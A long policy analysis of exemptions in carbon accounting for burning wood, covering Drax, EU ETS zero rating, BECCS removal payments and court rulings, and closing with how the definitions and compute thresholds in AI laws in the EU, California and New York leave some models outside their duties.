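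In April 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that biomass generators risked "marking their own homework". The committee and the National Audit Office both complained that the government did not know how much of any generator's wood would fail the criteria if it were checked, but neither found that Drax's wood had failed.

A former Drax employee made a more serious allegation at an employment tribunal in 2025. She said the company had misled the government and the public about its wood and had dismissed her for raising concerns. Drax denied her claims, and the two sides settled, so the tribunal never ruled on the evidence.

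Drax had commissioned reports on its Canadian supply chain from the accountancy firm KPMG. Ofgem read them during its investigation, along with more than 3,000 other documents, and found no evidence in them that Drax had broken the conditions for its subsidy. The reports remain confidential because Drax says legal privilege covers them. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, asked Ofgem to explain publicly how it had used the reports, but thought it would be disproportionate to press Drax to release them.

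The accountants Forvis Mazars began the independent audit in September 2025. They are examining what Drax reported about forest type and sawlogs for the year to March 2024, across 98% of its supply chain. They are working to "reasonable assurance", a higher standard that requires them to test enough to state positively that the data are right. Drax commissioned the audit and pays for it. Ofgem agreed the terms and observes the work.

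The first phase of the independent audit of Drax covered Canada. According to Ofgem's *Progress update on independent audit of Drax*, the auditors found the data materially correct but said Drax needed to document its methods and assumptions better. They had yet to review the other countries. Ofgem will publish a summary when the audit ends but not the full report, which it considers commercially sensitive. Shanks (2026) told Parliament in May that the findings would help the authorities target their checks from 2027 (*Drax Power Station*).

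The Canadian result reflects well on Drax's record-keeping, but it covers a later year than the one Ofgem criticised. "Materially correct" means that Drax described the forests properly, and a correct return can still record wood from an old forest.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces disclosure rules for listed companies, opened a third inquiry in August 2025. It examined whether Drax's annual reports for 2021 to 2023 had misled investors about the sustainability of its Canadian wood. The FCA closed the case in June 2026, having found no evidence that justified further action. In Drax's *Closure of Investigation by the FCA*, Gardiner said the company had cooperated throughout and was pleased with the outcome. Campaigners who had cited the open inquiry as a reason to doubt Drax's compliance can no longer do so. But the FCA was judging statements to shareholders, a narrower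 matter than the condition of the forests.

### The contract for 2027 to 2031

Drax's existing subsidies end in March 2027. In November 2025, while the audit was under way, the company signed a CfD for the four years after that with the Low Carbon Contracts Company, the government-owned body that manages these contracts. Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) gives the price as £109.90 per MWh in 2012 money, which Ember converts to £157 in 2024 money.

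| Term | Until March 2027 | April 2027 to March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Market price plus certificates worth about £70 per MWh for three units; CfD for the fourth | CfD at £109.90 per MWh (2012 prices) for all four |
| Output | Runs about two thirds of the time | Subsidy for up to 27% of full output, about 6 million MWh a year |
| Yearly subsidy | £999 million in 2025 | About £460 million, by Ember's estimate |
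| Wood that must meet the land criteria | 70% | 100% |
| Supply-chain limit | 55.6 g per megajoule | 36.6 g per megajoule |
| Wood from primary and old-growth forest | No outright ban | No subsidy |
| Standard of audit | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |

The total subsidy roughly halves because Drax will generate much less subsidised power. Ember's estimate works out at about £77 per MWh, more than either scheme pays now. Under the contract, the Low Carbon Contracts Company also receives 30% of yearly profits above £160 million and 60% of those above £210 million, according to Pocklington (2025), a letter to MPs from the energy department's most senior official.

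The cap is 38% of full output in winter and 16% in summer, and Drax must generate at least 33% in winter and 11% in summer. The cap applies only to subsidised power, so Drax can sell as much additional power as it likes at market prices, and will probably do so when those prices cover the cost of pellets. In those hours a competing gas plant has to buy carbon allowances and Drax does not, so zero rating still favours wood power that receives no subsidy.

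Drax says its supply-chain emissions in 2024 were less than half the government's limit at the time, which puts them below 28 g, so the new limit of 36.6 g requires no reduction. Raising the share of wood that must meet the sourcing rules from 70% to 100% is stricter, because a supplier of 14% of the wood could previously fail them without consequences. If a consignment breaks the rules, Drax can lose the subsidy for all the power generated from it, and repeated material breaches can end the contract.

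The ban on subsidising wood from primary and old-growth forest depends on definitions. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees note that no universal definition of these forests exists and that official forest maps are often incomplete. They quote Drax telling Parliament that the ban applies to material that comes directly from the forest. That wording appears to exempt sawdust from a mill that cuts old trees for timber. A carbon argument for this exemption is that the sawdust would exist anyway, but the exemption does not protect the trees.

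The government justifies the contract mainly as a way to keep the electricity supply secure. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement by the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2025) cites advice from the national system operator that Drax is important to security of supply from 2027 to 2031. Building gas plants in time to replace it would be risky. The department also calculated that the contract would save consumers £170 million a year in subsidy compared with procuring gas capacity. It criticised the old arrangements for allowing "unacceptably large profits" and demanding too little on sustainability, and said that burning wood without carbon capture is "not a long-term solution".

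These are good reasons to keep a large power station available on windless winter evenings. They do not depend on its emissions being zero, and the alternative is gas, which emits less CO2 per MWh than wood. Ember expects the station to emit about 5.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year under the contract, or roughly 970 kg per MWh. Modern gas plants generating the same 6 million MWh would emit about 2.2 million tonnes. The difference of 3.6 million tonnes a year is the initial carbon debt, before any credit for regrowth or avoided decay.

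Drax says it will save about 4 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent over the four years by displacing higher-carbon generation. Its chimney will emit about 23 million tonnes in that time, more than coal plants would emit for the same output. The claimed saving is possible only if nearly all the CO2 from the wood counts as zero.

By September 2026 Drax had contracted for essentially all the pellets it needs from outside suppliers for the new period, according to Biomass Magazine's *Drax provides update on biomass contracting for Drax Power Station*. According to Pocklington, it plans to buy about 80% of its fuel from the United States and stop using Canadian wood. This would remove the source of most of the controversy, and it would make the carbon balance depend even more on the pine and hardwood forests of the American South.

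### A permit to capture carbon

In August 2026 the Environment Agency, which regulates industrial pollution in England, gave Drax permission to add carbon capture to two of its four units. The equipment would absorb CO2 from the flue gas in a solvent and compress it for storage under the North Sea. According to the agency's *Environmental permit variation granted to Drax Power Limited*, it has to grant a permit if the operator meets the legal requirements, which include avoiding unacceptable harm to the environment or human health. Drax had applied in 2023, and the agency asked for a fuller assessment of air pollution, including substances that might form in the capture plant.

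The permit removes a legal obstacle, but operation still depends on government funding, according to the agency's decision as reported in *Drax receives carbon-capture permit as funding question remains* (Salvador, 2026). Ember puts the new subsidy required at around £30 billion and notes that Drax has been distancing itself from the investment. Drax says that keeping the option open could eventually save about £15 billion. If the equipment is built, how much carbon it really removes from the atmosphere, if any, will still depend on how harvesting affects the forest, which was not part of the test for the permit.

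### What the origin of wood can show

An audit of origin can establish which mill made the pellets, where the mill bought its wood, whether the harvest was legal, and whether the quantities bought and sold match. Auditors who visit the forest can also see whether the owner replanted. This evidence can expose illegal logging and wood from protected forest, and without it no one could enforce a rule that distinguishes between kinds of wood.

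A payback period depends on facts that no delivery document contains. Suppose two truckloads of pine arrive from the same certified plantation. One consists of thinnings that no other buyer wanted. The other comes from a stand that the owner would have left to grow for fifteen more years without the pellet mill's offer. Both loads are legal, count as sustainable and have the same supply-chain emissions, so an auditor should pass both. Only harvesting the second gives up fifteen years of growth. The documents also cannot show whether the electricity replaced coal, gas or wind power.

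The sustainability test and the carbon question overlap in the profiling data. To make a payback estimate, an analyst would need to know, among the first things, the forest type, the share of sawlogs, and the split between residues and whole trees. Ofgem says the government collects information on primary forests and sawlogs partly because their use affects carbon emissions. Yet under the rules in force since 2015, nobody has to verify these data and no payment depends on them.

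Under the new contract, Drax will have to report in more detail, down to each pellet mill. With verified data, an analyst could match each mill to surveys of nearby forests and estimate a carbon payback period for each type of wood Drax buys. The estimate would be rough, and no term in the contract would use it, so Drax would receive the same price per MWh for electricity from wood with an eighty-year payback period as from wood with a five-year one.

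## Changing the rule: what reforms did and left undone

Governments that wanted less wood burned, or better wood, have mostly kept counting its CO2 as zero and changed related rules. Some set conditions that wood must meet before its CO2 counts as zero. Others cut the subsidies for wood-fired plants or took wood off the list of renewable fuels that qualify for them. Scientists and campaigners have proposed charging for the CO2 released when wood is burned, which would end the zero count.

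### Conditions on the zero

RED II set the first EU-wide sustainability conditions for solid wood in 2018. Since 2023, operators in the EU ETS have had to meet these conditions before reporting the CO2 from burning wood as zero, whereas previously all wood counted as zero.

Article 29 of the directive lists the conditions. The country of harvest needs laws, with monitoring and enforcement, to ensure that loggers cut legally, felled areas regenerate and nature reserves stay protected. The laws must also limit damage to soil and wildlife and preserve the forest's long-term capacity to produce wood. If the laws don't meet these conditions, a supplier can show that the managers of the particular sourcing area do. The country-level route exists largely because inspecting each of Europe's millions of small forest owners would be expensive.

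Wood can meet a separate condition on forest carbon if it comes from a party to the Paris Agreement with suitable land-sector accounts. American wood stopped qualifying this way when the United States left the agreement, so its suppliers now have to show that management of the sourcing area maintains or increases forest carbon over the long term. That test compares the forest with its own past, so a forest would pass even if the fuel harvest made its carbon stock grow more slowly.

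Plants that started up between 2021 and 2025 also had to show a greenhouse gas saving of at least 70%, calculated without counting the CO2 from burning. RED III, which member states had to put into national law by May 2025, raised the minimum to 80% for new plants and, by 2030, for most older ones. The pellets from tree trunks in the earlier example have an official saving of 83%, so they also pass the stricter test.

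RED III does more to protect land. It restricts fuel wood from primary and old-growth forests, discourages the removal of stumps and roots, and asks for limits on large clear-cuts. It also covers smaller plants by lowering the threshold for solid biomass from 20 megawatts of heat input to 7.5. These rules should keep some of the worst wood out of European boilers, but none of them sets a maximum carbon payback period.

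Meanwhile, a 2023 amendment to the ETS Directive widened the exemption in one respect. From 2026, plants that get more than 95% of their emissions from qualifying biomass, averaged over five years, are excluded from the system altogether, rather than staying in it with their biomass emissions counted as zero. Lawmakers wanted to stop such plants from collecting free allowances they didn't need. A plant that burned the mix in the earlier worked report year after year would be excluded. Anyone who wanted to charge these plants for their CO2 would first have to bring them back into the system.

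### Limits on subsidy

RED III also requires governments to design their financial support so that wood goes first to products, then to extending the life of those products, then to reuse, recycling, energy and, last, disposal. A government can depart from this order if its energy supply is at risk, or if local industry cannot use the wood for anything better.

Member states must end direct financial support for burning sawlogs, veneer logs, industrial-grade roundwood, stumps and roots. The restriction on roundwood depends on how each member state defines industrial grade. Pulpwood counts, but crooked, knotty or undersized logs that industry cannot use do not, and each state decides which logs those are. The two camps disagree most about this wood, as the disputed payback periods showed.

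The firmest limit bars new or renewed support for electricity from forest biomass in plants that make only electricity and waste the heat. The clause, quoted in *Should EU citizens pay to prop up Drax* (Booth, 2026), has exceptions for the EU's outermost regions, for regions moving away from coal, and for plants that capture and store their CO2.

By Booth's figures, electricity-only plants burned the equivalent of about 17.5 million tonnes of freshly cut wood in 2024, out of around 350 million tonnes of solid biomass the EU burned for heat and power. If the two figures are comparable, the bar on support covers about 5% of the total. Combined heat and power plants and heating boilers, which burn far more biomass, can still receive support.

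The European Parliament had wanted to go further. In September 2022 it voted to end most support for "primary woody biomass", meaning wood taken straight from the forest, and to cap the amount that countries could count towards their renewable energy targets. Sweden, Finland, the Baltic states, forest owners and the bioenergy industry opposed both measures, and negotiators dropped them in March 2023. Wood heats many towns in those countries and supports rural jobs. The vote also came seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when governments were looking for alternatives to Russian gas.

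Logs that no longer qualify for a subsidy can still count as zero-emission fuel. At the allowance price of about €86 that Booth gives for October 2026, burning a tonne of wood instead of coal saves a plant around €127 in allowances, and burning it instead of gas saves about €75. That may be enough for plants already running to burn these logs without a subsidy.

### Taking wood off the list

Some governments have removed wood, or certain kinds of it, from the class of fuels that earn renewable energy support.

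| Place | When | What lost support | What kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2012 and 2022 | Inefficient wood power, then new wood-fired power stations generally | Efficient plants, until 2022 |
| Australia | 2022 | Electricity from native forest wood | Plantation wood |
| Netherlands | 2022 | New subsidies for low-temperature heat from wood | Subsidies already granted |
| South Korea | 2025 | New plants, and wood burned in state-owned coal plants | Private plants, at declining rates |

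Massachusetts came closest to judging wood power by its carbon balance. After the Manomet study, the state required wood-fired power stations to turn at least half of their fuel's energy into useful heat or power, which a plant making only electricity cannot do. The stations also had to show that over 20 years their greenhouse gas emissions, including the change in forest carbon, would be at least 50% below those of a new gas plant.

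The earlier worked example shows roughly how demanding this test is. Twenty years after wood from live trees is burned to generate a megawatt-hour (MWh) of power, 711 kg of the 1,061 kg of CO2 emitted is still in the air despite regrowth. Half of the gas plant's emissions would be 184 kg. Burning branches that would have rotted anyway leaves about 19 kg. Wood from live trees therefore fails by a wide margin, while residues can pass. No EU condition makes this distinction.

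Australia has twice reversed its rule on native forest wood. A Labor government excluded the wood from the national renewable energy scheme in 2011, a conservative coalition restored it in 2015, and Labor excluded it again in December 2022. The coalition and the timber industry argued that power stations would only be using waste that loggers otherwise burn or leave to rot. Their opponents feared that a market for the waste would keep unprofitable logging going. The two sides disagreed about what would happen to the forests and the waste if power stations didn't use the wood, and neither settled the question with measurements before changing the rule.

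Heat supply was the main difficulty in the Netherlands, where many planned district heating networks were to burn wood until geothermal or waste heat became available. The government stopped granting new subsidies for wood-fired heat in April 2022 but honoured existing ones. South Korea made a similar compromise, ending support immediately for state-owned plants but reducing it much more slowly for private owners, who had invested relying on the old rules.

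All four reforms changed who gets paid but left the emission factor unchanged. A Dutch power station that burns qualifying wood without any subsidy therefore still reports its CO2 as zero.

### The American test of a blanket exemption

In 2010 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that required permits for large new sources of greenhouse gases from January 2011, with no exception for wood. A permit requires the owner to use the best available technology for controlling emissions. Forest owners objected, and in July 2011 the agency deferred the requirement for three years for all biogenic CO2 while it studied the science. A court later examined this exemption.

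The agency said that some biomass fuels probably had a negligible effect on the carbon balance and others a significant one, and it exempted all of them until it could tell them apart. The Center for Biological Diversity and other environmental groups sued.

In July 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against the deferral. Agencies may sometimes carry out a law in stages, but the majority found that the EPA had not explained what full compliance would look like, so nobody could judge whether the deferral was a step towards it. The majority also found that the agency had not properly justified rejecting a narrower exemption. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, went further in a separate opinion, writing that the law gave the EPA no power to distinguish biogenic CO2 from any other kind.

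The ruling had little practical effect. The deferral was due to expire in July 2014, and a month earlier the Supreme Court decided that greenhouse gas emissions alone did not require a plant to get a permit.

The scientific work may have been more useful than the lawsuit. The EPA drafted a method for adjusting a plant's emissions according to its fuel:

net biogenic emissions = emissions at the stack × biogenic assessment factor

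A factor of 0 reproduces the exemption and a factor of 1 treats wood like coal. A plant that emitted 100,000 tonnes from fuel with a factor of 0.3 would count as emitting 30,000. When the agency's outside science advisers reviewed the draft in 2012, they criticised much of the method but agreed that carbon neutrality had to be a conclusion about a particular fuel and how it is produced, not an assumption made in advance.

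Congress took the opposite course in May 2017, when it used a spending law to tell the EPA and the energy and agriculture departments to adopt policies that "reflect the carbon-neutrality of forest bioenergy", provided that using the wood does not convert forest to other uses. Senators from timber states such as Maine had pressed for this to protect forestry jobs and the market for low-grade wood. Congress repeated the instruction in later spending laws, and in April 2018 the EPA announced that it would treat CO2 from burning wood from managed forests as carbon neutral in future rules.

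Congress turned a temporary and explicitly uncertain exemption into an instruction with no end date. Its only condition is that the land stays forest, and a clear-cut oak stand with an eighty-year carbon payback period meets it. The court had asked the agency for better reasons for the exemption, but Congress did not have to give any.

### Charging at the chimney

In 2009, Searchinger and colleagues proposed counting CO2 wherever it leaves a chimney and then crediting any extra plant growth. The proposal still has supporters. Booth wants wood-burning power stations to buy emission allowances as other emitters do. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona takes a less blunt approach in a report on carbon removal, calling for an urgent revision of zero rating so that the accounts reflect what biomass use does to the carbon in ecosystems (Bellona 2025).

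No national carbon market appears to have adopted the proposal for all wood. The EU ETS applies the full emission factor only to wood that fails the criteria. Under New York State's 2019 climate law, officials included CO2 emissions from burning wood and biofuels in the state's reported gross total, without charging anyone for them.

The cost to households helps explain the resistance. A heating plant that turns 90% of its wood's energy into heat emits about 448 kg of CO2 per MWh of heat. At €86 a tonne, charging for all of that CO2 would add roughly €39 per MWh, or €580 a year for a home that uses 15 MWh. Much of that home's heat may come from sawdust and branches, for which the full charge would be wrong anyway. A government could return the money to households. It could also apply something like the American factor, but it would then have to defend a number for each type of fuel, which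 is harder to administer than counting them all as zero.

### What the EU court reviewed

Two rulings by the EU General Court concern the EU taxonomy, a classification of the economic activities that investors may describe as environmentally sustainable. Neither decided whether burning wood should count as zero emissions, because the taxonomy doesn't set emission factors. Even if wood burning had lost its place in the taxonomy, power stations could still have counted its emissions as zero.

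ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's rules on when burning wood counts as sustainable, and lost in September 2025 (T-579/22). The Commission had based those rules on existing EU standards for burning wood, with some additions. Brick Court Chambers' *General Court concludes that burning wooden biomass and manufacturing virgin plastic feedstock* (2025), a summary from the chambers of ClientEarth's barrister, explains that the law's demand for "conclusive scientific evidence" set a lower threshold than the phrase suggests. The Commission also did not have to cover a product's whole life cycle, including later uses, where that was hard to model.

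The German group Robin Wood and others brought the second case (T-575/22). They made twelve complaints, six about forestry and six about bioenergy, and the court rejected them all in March 2026. Lo Nostro and Abnett reported for Reuters that the judges found the Commission could not be faulted for declining to align its criteria with the Paris Agreement beyond what EU law requires.

The standard of review explains much of this outcome. According to the EU General Court, the Commission has broad discretion in technical matters, and judges may not replace its assessment with their own. To win, challengers need evidence that makes the Commission's factual assessments implausible. Evidence that favours one side of a scientific dispute will often fall short, because the other side remains plausible. The court concluded that the Commission was entitled to call burning wood sustainable, so the summary's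 headline is wrong to say that the court itself concluded it was.

One of the rejected complaints concerned another exemption. Under the taxonomy, forest owners normally have to carry out a climate benefit analysis, which compares the forest's carbon balance over 30 years with its balance under business as usual, but owners of holdings under 13 hectares do not. The Commission said it wanted to spare small owners the paperwork, and that they still had to meet the other requirements. The applicants called this a manifest error, but the court let the exemption stand.

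The Commission's reason for exempting small holdings is fair, since the analysis might cost the owner of five hectares more than the green label is worth. But a hectare of beech holds the same amount of carbon in a small holding as in a large one. A thousand exempt holdings of 12 hectares add up to 12,000 hectares on which nobody has to make the comparison with business as usual.

### How stored CO2 becomes a negative number

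The next chance to change the zero rating came in July 2026, with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), numbered COM(2026) 616, which would revise the ETS for the years after 2030. None of the sixteen points in its summary revises zero rating, and the amended Article 14 would keep the present rule that biomass counts as zero if it meets the RED criteria. The proposal would add a payment for storing the CO2.

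The payment depends on counting wood burning as zero. A coal plant that captured 90% of its CO2 would store 806 of the 896 kg it produces per MWh underground and owe allowances for the other 90. However much it captured, it could not report negative emissions.

A wood-fired plant with the same equipment produces 1,061 kg of CO2 and stores 955 kg. If the ETS counted its CO2 at the chimney, the plant would owe allowances for the remaining 106 kg. But zero rating enters its emissions as zero, so subtracting the stored CO2 gives minus 955 kg. The two results differ by 1,061 kg, the amount that zero rating leaves out. The negative figure is correct only if the forest has already taken back all the carbon that the plant burned.

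Whether the atmosphere has 955 kg less CO2 depends on what would have happened otherwise. The table uses the growth and decay curves from the earlier example. It leaves out the supply chain, any fossil power the plant replaces, and the extra wood needed to run the capture equipment.

| What would otherwise have happened to the wood | ETS entry (kg) | Real change at once (kg) | After 25 years (kg) | After 100 years (kg) |
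|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same plant would have burned it without capture | −955 | −955 | −955 | −955 |
| Branches would have rotted | −955 | +106 | −948 | −955 |
| Trees would have stood without growing | −955 | +106 | −311 | −811 |
| Trees would have kept storing 3 kg a year | −955 | +106 | −236 | −511 |

Booth argues that BECCS with forest wood does not produce negative emissions, because it buries carbon that trees took from the air decades ago. This is true at first for wood that the plant would not otherwise have burned, but it becomes false as the forest regrows, and within a few years for branches.

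The first row best supports the Commission's case. If an existing heating plant would burn the same wood for the next twenty years anyway, fitting capture equipment keeps the full 955 kg out of the air straight away. But the payment can change how much wood people burn. If it keeps an old plant open or leads to new ones, a lower row of the table applies. Bellona warned before the proposal appeared that letting biomass-based removals into the ETS would probably deplete the land sink further. In a 2024 modelling paper, Sultani and Osorio found that admitting removals would be cost-effective overall, with more than 60 million tonnes entering the market each year by 2050. They also identified a risk of excessive biomass use and recommended admitting removals in three stages, each dependent on first reducing the risks.

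Under the proposal, the Commission would auction 250 million extra allowances between 2031 and 2040 and spend the proceeds on an equal number of removal units. The units could come from stored biogenic CO2 or from machines that take CO2 directly out of the air. Each extra allowance lets a factory or airline emit a tonne, and each removal is supposed to cancel it. If all the removals were like those in the table's last row, only about 62 million tonnes of the 250 million would have left the air after 25 years. That is a worst case, and the machines do not have this problem, but the benefit of storing biogenic CO2 depends heavily on where the wood comes from.

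The budget may be the tighter limit. The proposal sets aside another 10 million allowances in case removals cost more than allowances, which is expected according to the recitals. At €86 each, all 260 million would raise €22.4 billion, or about €89 per tonne removed. Unless allowance prices rise substantially, that will not buy much BECCS. Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, a paper from the German policy institute SWP, similarly judge that the proposal offers too little incentive to scale up BECCS.

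Operators could also use their own removals to offset their fossil emissions. A company that emits 300,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 and stores 400,000 tonnes of biogenic CO2 would owe no allowances, but it would not earn new ones for the remaining 100,000 tonnes. To avoid counting the company's removals twice, the Commission would buy 300,000 fewer removals and cancel 300,000 of the extra allowances. A plant that burns almost only wood has hardly any fossil emissions to offset. This may explain why Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish heating company building a large capture plant, welcomes the idea but wants every ETS company to be free to buy removals from others.

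The proposal leaves the Commission to specify the "order of capture" for mixed CO2, which could matter a great deal to waste incinerators. They burn plastic and food scraps together and would enter the ETS from 2031. Suppose an incinerator emits 60,000 tonnes of biogenic and 40,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 and captures half of the total. If the fossil CO2 counts as captured first, the plant owes no allowances and has 10,000 tonnes of removals to sell. If the biogenic CO2 counts first, it owes 40,000 allowances and can sell 50,000 tonnes of removals. With allowances at €86 and removals at an assumed €150, the plant would bury the same amount of CO2 under either rule but earn €1.5 million under the first and about €4.1 million under the second, after buying allowances.

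### The negotiations to December 2026

The Commission's consultation on the reform drew 540 responses, and a large majority of those consulted supported including permanent removals, with safeguards so that they do not replace cuts in emissions. The EU's scientific advisory board had similarly recommended bringing removals in progressively, according to Euronews (2025), and its head, Ottmar Edenhofer, warned that the promise of future capture could deter cuts today. INC's *EU* (2026), a notice from the international nut and dried fruit trade body, reports that the Commission has already adopted methods for certifying stored biogenic CO2, direct air capture and biochar, which is charcoal buried or mixed into soil.

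Since July, the pressure has mostly been to widen the payment. In *EU ETS review opens new opportunities for the energy transition* (2026), Bioenergy Europe welcomes the proposal on behalf of the industry and asks lawmakers to include biochar. Carbon Pulse's *Biochar “must be part of the solution” for EU ETS carbon removals* (2026) reports that the Parliament's lead negotiator also wants biochar considered, with "safety margins" and limits to protect the integrity of the market. Booth instead asks lawmakers to keep out both biochar and BECCS. She also fears that the planned link between the EU and UK carbon markets could let Drax claim about €1.2 billion a year. That would take a further decision, because the proposal covers only domestic removals and the UK is outside the EU.

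Public debate has focused on other issues. Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk* (2026) reported in November on a leaked compromise intended to protect industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups attacked its concessions on free allowances and international credits. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission aim to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027. If they keep Article 14 as the Commission drafted it, a tonne of CO2 from qualifying wood will still count as zero if it is emitted and as minus one tonne if it is stored underground.

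## Finding what AI rules leave out by definition

The wood case suggests four questions to ask about any exemption by definition:

1. What falls outside the count or the duty?
2. Who is supposed to account for it instead?
3. Does anyone measure whether the premise is true?
4. What would end the exemption?

The EU's carbon price does not cover CO2 from wood burned there. The country where the tree grew is supposed to record the loss of carbon. Nobody measures the harvest's effect on the forest for this purpose. Only a new law could end the exemption for the fuel as a whole.

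The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to document the models, assess their risks and report serious incidents. Most of what these laws leave out is excluded by their definitions rather than by a listed exception.

### Categories, thresholds and presumptions

An exemption by definition, or category exemption, leaves out a whole category. A threshold, such as the ETS limit for small airlines, depends on a quantity. A rebuttable presumption, such as the default oxidation factor, is an assumption that somebody may disprove. AI laws often combine these in one definition, so a reader has to check each part to see which one excludes a given model.

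AI thresholds nearly always use training compute, which measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Developers can calculate it from their hardware records, or from the size of the model and its training data. A fuel's weight is also a poor measure of climate harm by itself, but a known factor converts it into CO2. Nobody has a factor that converts FLOP into risk, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in their data, training methods and safeguards.

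### The gates of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that screens job applications, and separately regulates the general-purpose models inside many of them. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition excludes a model that does one thing extremely well, however much compute its developer used and however dangerous that thing may be.

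No instrument measures generality, so the European Commission added an indicative test in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. An April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission explains that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large data set, and that these kinds of output suit many different tasks.

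A model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech, and a sufficiently general model may fall inside the definition even if it is below the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duties that concern dangerous capabilities apply only to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user might, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

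Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros.

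A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a rejected argument does not delay them.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. This power, which has no equivalent in the EU's wood rules, lets the Commission end one model's exemption based on evidence about that model, without a new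 law.

But the power to designate a model covers only models that already meet the definition. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, applies only to "a general-purpose AI model".

The Act would treat three hypothetical models differently. A large text model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. A smaller text model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP but performs just as well because its developer had better data. Its developer has only the basic duties unless the European Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. A protein model also took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but it reads and writes only protein sequences. That is forty times the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but the model fails the indicative test because it doesn't generate language, images or video. Unless the Commission decides that the model is general-purpose,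 its developer has no duties under the rules for models, and the Commission cannot designate it, whatever the results of a safety test. The Commission's power under Article 92 to evaluate models itself also covers only general-purpose ones.

### Research and military use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* adds that research, development and prototyping are exempt until the system or model is released. The duties for general-purpose models therefore start when a developer places one on the EU market.

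Presumably the premise is that a model still in the laboratory can do the public little harm. This is more plausible for a small prototype than for a powerful model that a company's own staff use every day. The Commission's guidelines narrow the exemption by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers build its successor may still be exempt if its sole purpose is scientific research.

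The military exclusion covers AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer who sells the same general-purpose model to an army and to banks still has all the duties for that model.

Here the law at least specifies who should account for what it leaves out. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* cites the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and calls public international law the more appropriate framework for defence. International law requires many states to review new weapons before using them, but it sets no tests for AI models, and the results of these reviews are rarely public.

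### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment left unchanged the definition of a general-purpose model, the articles on systemic risk, the criteria for designation, and the exclusions for research and military use. The main delays concern high-risk AI systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

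The 10^25 threshold also remains in the text dated 27 July 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

The Omnibus did add to the Act a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban applies to a supplier if producing such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has no adequate safeguards. It has no compute threshold or generality condition, so it covers a small open-source image generator as well as a large commercial one.

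This kind of rule is easier to write for images than for weapons. Anyone can recognise a forbidden picture, but evaluators have to judge, without making a pathogen themselves, whether a model would help someone make one. Even so, the ban is an example, in the same Act, of a duty that depends on what a system does.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model must therefore both exceed the compute threshold and meet these three criteria to count as a frontier model.

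The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model.

The law is less clear when a second company does the later training. The model's total compute would still exceed 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train someone else's frontier model further therefore probably has no duties.

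New York copied these definitions, and law firms there are cautious about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

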